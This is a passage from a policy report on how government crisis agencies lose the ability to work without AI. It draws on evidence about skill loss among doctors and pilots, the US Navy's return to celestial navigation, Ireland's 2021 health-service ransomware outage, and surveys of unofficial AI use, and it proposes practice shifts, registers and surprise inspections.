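Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, so something else may have changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, doing almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The patients were also slightly younger, although detection still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. With the software running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. A loss of skill that the software only partly made up for could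 explain this, but so could a change in the patients or busier doctors.

Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less focused and less motivated without the software. The cause matters to a crisis centre, because an officer who has stopped paying attention may recover within a shift, while one who has forgotten how to compile a summary needs retraining.

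*Augmentation or erosion*, the review of AI in medicine, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill this way. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for the kinds of patients the doctors saw, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

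The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest this explanation. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out some loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

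Airlines have worried for much longer about pilots losing skills to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off parts of the automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the navigation task without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

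The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of it. All 16 said that something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so a crisis centre should not run the same exercise every year.

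These results do not prove that automation caused the weakness, because nobody tested the pilots before they began using it. But pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew made more navigation errors. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, found that recent practice predicted precise manual flying better than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots.

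A duty officer's work depends more on understanding a situation than on manual control. The US aviation study *Cognitive Skill Degradation* tested 24 pilots, a third of whom were flying regularly while the rest had not flown for six months to two years. Their ability to collect and combine information seemed to decline more than their ability to plan or communicate. The evidence is thin because each group had only eight pilots, and time away did not explain all of the decline.

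### What practice costs

American pilots must have practised within the past six months to fly on instruments, a limit that Casner and colleagues trace to research on how quickly people forget. A crisis centre with 50 staff could set a stricter rule at modest cost. If each person worked one eight-hour shift a month without AI, the centre would give up 600 shifts a year, worth about $410,000. With a 2% yearly chance of a crisis in which staff must work without AI, the practice would pay for itself if it averted $21 million of loss in that crisis.

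This is a small fraction of the $375 million in the first budget because it assumes that the centre employs the 50 people anyway. Once a government has used AI to cut the team to 20, practice can keep only four round-the-clock posts ready, and restoring the others means paying full salaries again. It is therefore cheapest to decide how many people to keep before anyone leaves.

Staff who practise without AI also lose its help while they do so. According to Budzyń and colleagues, pooled results from 20 randomised trials showed that AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors detected adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that switched the software off for 100 patients to keep its doctors in practice could expect to miss adenomas in about eight more of them. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary clinics, but a hospital that practises on real patients still accepts some harm now to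 prevent more later.

EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand in simulators and, where feasible, on real flights, after considering the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. The agency is more cautious than its American counterpart about practice on normal flights, and its recommendations are not mandatory. European airlines' policies range from using full automation whenever possible to switching it off whenever possible. Pilots' dependence on automation seems to persist. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills.

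An operations centre can avoid most of the harm by leaving the AI running in another room. The team on shift would work from telephone calls and original messages, while a supervisor read the AI summary and interrupted only if the team missed something urgent. At the end of the shift they would compare the team's assessment with the summary. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement for hospitals in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to the Polish study. It includes scheduled "AI-off practice" and separate audits of how well staff work with and without AI. They think it is reasonable for doctors to practise some skills less as tools take over, provided the institution preserves what it needs when the tool fails.

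### The US Navy and the sextant

The US Navy has already dropped a manual skill and paid to bring it back. In celestial navigation, sailors work out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant. Satellite positioning is far more accurate, and the Navy gradually phased out the older method. According to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*, it dropped the ship inspections and then the exam questions on celestial navigation in the mid-1990s. The Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the skill in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*.

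The decision had a sensible reason. New officers had to learn a complex electronic chart system, and Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed Navy training, told Michigan Public (2016) that "we don't have infinite training time available". A crisis agency that gave up manual drills to make room for AI training would make the same choice.

The Navy brought back celestial navigation in stages as concern grew about attacks on satellite signals and computers. Ships' navigators began learning the method again in 2011, according to Ocean Navigator, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015. But the academy added only three hours to an existing course, and AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* called the lessons "brief". For a class of 1,000, that is 3,000 hours in total, or less than two years of full-time work for one person. The Navy also added the skill to its manual of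 what every officer must know, which makes it harder for a later commander to drop it quietly.

Three hours is enough to explain celestial navigation but not to make anyone good at it. Nearly 600 midshipmen also saw it in use on summer cruises, the U.S. Navy reported. The preparation aboard the warship USS Essex, which planned to navigate for five days without electronics, better shows what competence takes. The officer who proposed the voyage wanted the crew to calculate positions by hand, without even the Navy's navigation software, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. To prepare, junior officers and sailors took a series of classes and practised with sextants. They then plotted the ship's course on paper during two ocean crossings and checked it against satellite positions, according to GeoGarage's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025).

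In 2026 the Navy lengthened its navigation course for surface ships from five weeks to seven, combining traditional methods with modern systems, according to the Department of War. Only part of the extra time goes to the sextant, but the increase shows how much longer it takes to train people on both the tool and its fallback.

A sextant usually gives a position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough in mid-ocean but not in a harbour. The Navy accepts this reduced accuracy. It was also lucky that some crews, such as that of the Bonhomme Richard, kept teaching celestial navigation on the job while it was off the curriculum. An agency that lets its last experienced map-maker retire may have nobody left to teach the others.

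### Ireland's hospitals without computers

The Navy has not yet lost its satellites in a war, but Ireland's public health service lost the use of its computers on 14 May 2021, when criminals encrypted many of its systems and demanded a ransom. The service shut down the rest to stop the attack from spreading, and staff across the country went back to pen and paper during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Much of the emergency work continued, including ambulance services, emergency departments and the COVID-19 vaccination programme. Most Irish hospitals still kept patients' notes on paper, so doctors could often read a patient's history and staff knew how to write one. This would have been harder in a hospital that had replaced its paper notes with AI summaries.

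Other services were badly disrupted, with appointments down by about 80% in some areas. On the first day, the Rotunda maternity hospital in Dublin cancelled most outpatient visits for women less than 36 weeks pregnant. Doctors could not call up earlier scans, laboratories had to pass on results by telephone or by hand, and some cancer patients had to move to private hospitals for radiotherapy. Staff could keep working on paper, but they could not get information that existed only on a computer.

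The criminals handed over a decryption key after six days, without receiving a ransom, but the health service still needed until September to restore nearly all its systems. FEMA asks US agencies to sustain essential functions for 30 days, about a quarter of that time. Volunteers can work double shifts for a weekend, but a four-month outage needs relief crews, which is why each post needs five people.

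An independent review by the consultancy PwC found that the service had no prepared list of which clinical systems to restore first, so teams spent the early days deciding the order. Such a list costs almost nothing to write. The attack's direct cost was at least €80 million, not counting the harm to patients whose care was delayed.

Ireland's experience shows that staff can improvise a manual service when they used something like it the week before, and that the service will be slow, incomplete and exhausting. The attack did not involve a failure of AI, and it is little evidence of how people would cope with a system that kept running but gave false answers.

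### The argument that agencies cannot afford people

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he told a conference, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back. He would let them run without a person only if they have minimal privileges and the agency has analysed its networks, separated them from outside ones and begun monitoring them continuously.

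Other officials at the conference disagreed. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep people in the loop. He compared removing them to handing a child a gun, because whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity work at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, thinks agencies need AI to defend against attackers who use it. He did not argue for reviewing everything, but he wants the government to keep "the expertise and the capability to say, 'that's not right.'"

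Rojas makes a strong case against reviewing every output. If an official took two minutes to approve each of the assistant's 5,000 decisions a day, the work would take 21 eight-hour shifts. The reduced manual service needs only five analysts a day. The cost of review grows with the amount of work AI does, whereas the cost of a fallback depends on the minimum service the government must deliver without AI. An agency could therefore accept his argument and still afford a fallback. It would also need Walsh's experts, because fewer people would be watching for errors, and the analysts who practise without AI are the obvious candidates.

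Cuts make it harder to keep people able to work without AI. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, points out that public institutions under strain have the most to gain from AI, because their staff are already stretched, but the least money for backups. Her main example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026 and runs a digital payroll for more than 800,000 people. She recommends a few contract terms, including a plan for operating when data, connections or staff fall below an acceptable level, and a named person who can pause the system or reverse its decisions. She argues that governments should demand these terms before they buy, because they lose their bargaining power once they depend on a system. She also warns that a long list of requirements would shut out smaller suppliers.

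A contract for an AI system cannot supply staff who can work without it, but a government can decide how many to keep when it signs the contract, before it has made any savings. Suppose an AI assistant would let a crisis centre cut its staff from 50 to 20, saving $4.5 million a year. If the centre kept ten of the other 30 to run a manual service, it would still save $3 million a year.

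## How unofficial use makes agencies depend on AI

A government can decide how many staff should stay able to work without AI only if it knows that AI is taking over their tasks. When staff use AI tools on their own phones or through free accounts, there is no contract or official decision to review. An agency can therefore lose the ability to provide a service manually even though nobody proposed giving it up.

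### From a private habit to a dependency

In a hypothetical regional emergency office, five planners write ten hazard briefings a day. Each briefing takes three hours by hand, so the work fills 30 of their 40 combined working hours each day.

1. Private trial: one planner starts drafting with a free chatbot. A briefing now takes her an hour, half of which she spends checking it.
2. Higher output: her colleagues copy her, and the manager, pleased with the pace, promises other agencies 20 briefings a day. By hand these would take 60 hours.
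3. Less checking: after months without a serious error, the planners check each briefing for ten minutes instead of thirty.
4. Empty posts: two planners leave. The other three still finish all 20 briefings in about 13 hours, so the manager does not replace them.
5. Outdated procedure: nobody opens the old template or the list of contacts, and half the phone numbers go out of date.
6. Dependence: the chatbot goes down. Three planners working by hand can write eight briefings a day if they do nothing else. Before anyone used AI, the office wrote ten and had time to spare.

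The manager may never have heard of the chatbot. Every choice he made was reasonable given what he could see.

No survey of public servants has followed one agency through this whole sequence, but some evidence supports the separate steps. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports that 28% of American state and local employees said staff rarely or never review AI-generated content. Posts also stay empty for reasons unrelated to AI. Nearly 60% of 1,975 public safety workers reported staff shortages in a survey publicised in the Elizabethton Star's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*. Many government lawyers told the Thomson Reuters Institute (2026) that their work keeps growing while staffing does not, and many are using AI to cope.

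A very small office can come to depend on AI without cutting a post. More than half of local emergency agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, according to *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). One official in the paper's workshops is the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction and uses large language models at night to research the plans he works on by day. His habit is effectively the office's procedure, and if he leaves, his successor will inherit the plans but perhaps no record of how he researched them.

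### The hurricane graphic

In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias struck the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of violent wind, might threaten the Alabama coast, and published it. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told the environmental news site Grist that he had been trying to make people in his county focus on the risk. She said the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but the graphic was not meteorologically accurate.

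Myers heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, so the published account is second-hand. It does not name the county or show that anyone acted on the graphic. It also does not show that the county depended on AI, since the manager could have passed on the official forecast instead. But it does show how easily unofficial work can reach the public under a government's name. A meteorologist could recognise this error, but a false entry in a list of open shelters might go unnoticed by everyone except the people who run them.

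Grist reports that most emergency management agencies do not let employees use generative AI, but that most experts, including Myers, think its use is probably pervasive in state and local disaster offices. Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management at Pierce College, said that official adoption was "pretty low" while staff used free tools or their own accounts. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, often sees good alerts that officials in her training sessions drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. These are the impressions of people who regularly meet emergency managers, and nobody has counted how many staff use AI.

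Greenberg and Anderson heard much the same from the 49 people in their workshops and interviews. Some had a language model approved by their organisation, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. The unofficial users said they entered only public information because they did not fully understand how the companies store data. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it does not prevent dependence, because staff can still end up unable to write plans without the chatbot.

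### Why officials use AI to write alerts

Many officials write alerts badly, and the consequences can be fatal. A few weeks after the 2017 Thomas Fire in California, heavy rain caused a mudslide in Montecito that killed 23 people. The county had told residents of its voluntary evacuation zone to stay alert and be prepared to leave, when most of them should have left immediately.

Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, describes an official who last sent an alert 15 years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching and a ringing phone. He thinks AI would probably do a better job than that official. Dale would let a chatbot draft his own alerts but would keep control of sending them.

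Sutton gave Grist the example of a New Mexico county's warning about flooding on the San Juan River, which told people to evacuate without saying who sent it, where the water was rising or who had to leave. In a few seconds, a model from the company EM1 produced a version that named the county, told people to go to higher ground and warned them to keep out of the floodwater. Sutton considered it far better, but she is not a neutral judge because EM1 used her research to train the model.

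The new version left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, which county staff would still have to fill in. It also dropped a reference to RVs from the line about the park sheltering people and pets, which could matter to a family with an RV deciding where to go. EM1's executives say the model already writes better than almost any emergency manager, but none of the company's roughly one hundred public customers uses it to automate weather alerts.

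Officials can write clear alerts without AI. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts written in a standard format from a prepared list of wording. People who received them understood and believed them more, and felt more able to act, than people who received alerts written in the current way. An official with that format on a printed card may need AI much less than the one Dale describes. The San Juan example compares AI with a hurried official, so it does not show whether AI would write better alerts than an official using the card. An office could have AI draft a card for each local hazard in a quiet month, then check and print the cards.

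*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. An official who sends an AI-drafted alert under her own name may keep that trust, but she could lose it if the alert turns out like the hurricane graphic.

### What surveys of public servants measure

Several organisations have surveyed public servants about their use of AI. Young's figures come from an online poll of 2,000 American state and local employees in January 2025. The consultancy KPMG in Canada (2025) surveyed 349 Canadian public servants that summer, some of whom work for its clients. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports a result from a survey of professionals by Thomson Reuters, which sells software to governments. Google sponsored Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption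 Index 2026* (2026), which covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The Public Service Association, a New Zealand union, surveyed 900 of its members, according to the NZ Herald.

| Source | What respondents told the researchers about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Whether their use of AI is "mandated by your employer" or "a matter of your own team's preference" | 34% mandated, 56% team's preference |
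| KPMG in Canada | Which tools they rely on, if they use AI for work | 50% public tools, 33% employer's tools, 17% both |
| Butler | Whether they use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned | About 27% of government professionals do |
| Public First | Whether they use personal logins, and whether they use AI for work without their manager knowing | 64% and 70%, but only among enthusiasts with poor access to approved tools |
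| NZ Herald | Whether they started using AI themselves or their work process required it | 94% started themselves |

Butler's figure measures unapproved use most directly. Preferring a tool or using a public chatbot is weaker evidence, because the employer may have approved the tool and the agency may allow the chatbot. Public First's high percentages describe a subgroup, so they don't show what share of all public servants hide their AI use. KPMG's answers imply that about 32% of all its respondents used public tools at least some of the time, not far from Butler's 27%.

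These figures may not apply to crisis staff. Only 8% of Young's respondents worked in public safety, and 54% of those never used AI at work. But Young's survey is the oldest of the five, and use has been growing quickly. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Gallup found that 43% of American public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023.

Survey results also depend on who responds. In the New Zealand union's survey, 55% said that AI was in use in their workplace. In a much broader census in 2025, the Public Service Commission found that 33% of public servants had used AI for work at least once and 14% used it regularly.

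All self-reports of AI use share some weaknesses. Staff who break a rule have a reason to deny it, even in an anonymous survey. Others do not know they are using AI because, as the research firm Forrester points out in *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, it may be inside a grammar checker or a report editor. How often people use AI also may not show how much they depend on it. Someone who uses it every day may still be able to work without it, while someone who uses it once a month may need it for a report that nobody else can write.

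Britain's survey of civil servants includes questions about how much time AI saves and whether it will change people's jobs, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*. The answers are useful because saved time lets a manager raise output or leave a post empty, but they do not measure dependence. A better measure would be when respondents last did the task without AI and how long it took.

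### How approved software leads to the same place

An agency can also become dependent on AI that it has formally approved. The US Energy Department says its incident-monitoring software replaces a "large team" needed for "coding and development", according to the inventory entry that FedScoop quotes. Stephen Weymouth of Georgetown University interprets this to mean that the software replaces federal employees who would have built and staffed a similar system. If he is right, nobody lost a job, but the department has no former team to call back. The department gave no details in the inventory of how it limits the risks, and it did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

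The US National Weather Service replaced human translation of its warnings, which it considered slow, laborious and prone to error, with an AI system that offered five languages, according to *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026). On 9 April 2025 the agency stopped translating warnings from English. The Associated Press reported that month that the supplier's contract had lapsed and that translations would resume. The lapse left some people without warnings they could read, even though the AI had not made a mistake.

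Other AI arrives in updates to software an agency already owns. A participant in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops said that people "woke up one day" to find it in their phones, office programs and email. An agency may therefore have no record of adopting AI because it never decided to. Jensen and colleagues found 1,179 AI products that could be relevant to emergency management, and more than 40% were general-purpose products not designed specifically for emergencies. A search for software with "emergency" in its name would miss most of those.

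Contractors' use of AI is even harder to detect, because surveys of public servants leave them out. Suppose the operations centre pays a company to inspect damaged bridges, and the company starts writing its reports with AI. The centre receives reports on the same template as before, while the engineers who used to write them move to other projects. A ban on AI in the centre does not bind the company unless the contract says so. The centre could require contractors to disclose AI use and to name the person who inspected each bridge.

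### Comparing the remedies

**Bans** probably reduce AI use and hide some of what remains. Of the Canadians in KPMG's survey who did not use AI for work, 12% said their employer prohibited it, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed. Public First found that a third of those who use AI privately but have poor access to approved tools never use it at work. But the experts Grist interviewed think use is widespread in agencies that forbid it. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, reported by Digital Today, 72% of office workers said they secretly used banned AI, but they were not public servants. Butler argues, without giving data, that bans push AI use out of view. Comparing similar agencies with and without a ban would be a better test.

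Senior officials can also get exceptions. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for special permission to use it. He uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which relays a Politico report based on unnamed officials. The officials said security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August. The agency said he had permission, with controls in place, and last used ChatGPT in mid-July.

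The public accounts do not resolve that difference in dates or include the conclusions of the department's review. On 5 February 2026 Senator Grassley (2026) asked for the approval records, the documents and the review's findings. The case concerns a possible leak by someone with permission, so it is weak evidence about secret use or dependence.

The evidence is better for **approved tools with logging**, at least as a protection against leaks. If the officials' account is right, monitoring on the department's network caught Gottumukkala's uploads, and it could not have caught them if he had typed the same text into his own phone. The New York State Association of Counties' *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026) found that 63% of 299 county employees use generative AI, mostly ChatGPT. The association recommends approved platforms, controlled access and audit logs.

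A good approved AI tool may end hidden use, but it will probably also increase total use, so the agency may become dependent on AI faster. Managers can at least track this in the tool's logs. If staff began 10% of situation summaries with the tool in January and 95% in December, a manager can schedule shifts without it while people still remember how to do the work.

Registers usually list the AI tools an agency uses, but the agency needs a list of the work it can no longer do without them. New Zealand compiled a cross-agency list of AI uses in 2026, but its next steps, according to Digital.govt.nz, include finding uses that agencies could share or expand. US agencies could turn the records of essential functions that FEMA already requires into a register of dependence by adding the AI that staff use, the people who can work without it and the result of their last attempt to do so. There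 is no evidence yet that such a register reduces dependence, but it would be inexpensive to try. Staff will not report using a private chatbot if they would be punished for it, so agencies should promise not to discipline anyone for past use they declare.

Agencies can set limits for each function, allowing AI where losing it would do little harm. A former White House and Pentagon staff officer, writing in War on the Rocks, would automate the routing of work between offices but have people frame a problem themselves before turning to AI. He also warns that uneven adoption leaves teams that depend on one another working at very different speeds. In a crisis centre, a team working by hand would look slow beside the others and be under pressure to use AI too.

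The argument rests on his experience, and nobody has tested it in a crisis agency. But staff are more likely to follow a narrow rule with an obvious reason than a general ban that colleagues ignore. An operations centre could allow AI for meeting notes, exercise scenarios and first translations, and forbid it for the duty officer's first account of events. The officer would need enough time to write it without AI, or the limit would fail for the same reason as a ban.

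### Why a written rule needs inspection

An emergency centre's manual may say that staff compile the emergency map without AI, and every official may sign it honestly, but the statement can still be false. A clerk, or a hospital that sends in figures, may have used a chatbot, or an update may have added an AI feature to the mapping software. Or two of the three people who knew how to draw the map may have retired, and the map may no longer be made at all.

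A manager cannot tell these cases apart by reading the finished map, because a map drawn with AI looks like one drawn without it. A jump in output can be a clue, so if an analyst who usually reads 200 reports a day hands in notes on 600, somebody should ask how. Software that claims to detect AI-written text would be of little use, because it could not show whether the analyst can do the work without AI.

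An inspector can test directly whether a centre depends on AI. She arrives without warning, collects the phones, disconnects the network and gives the shift the original reports and a blank map. She times the work and compares it with the centre's standard for degraded service. Separately, she checks which AI features are switched on in the software, and asks two or three contractors and hospitals how they produced their last reports. She records the date, the names and the time taken in the register, so the entry does not depend on anyone's honesty.

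A centre that already runs monthly practice shifts without AI could use two of them a year as inspections. If staff fail an inspection, the centre should offer training before it considers discipline, because staff who expect punishment will try to hide how they work.
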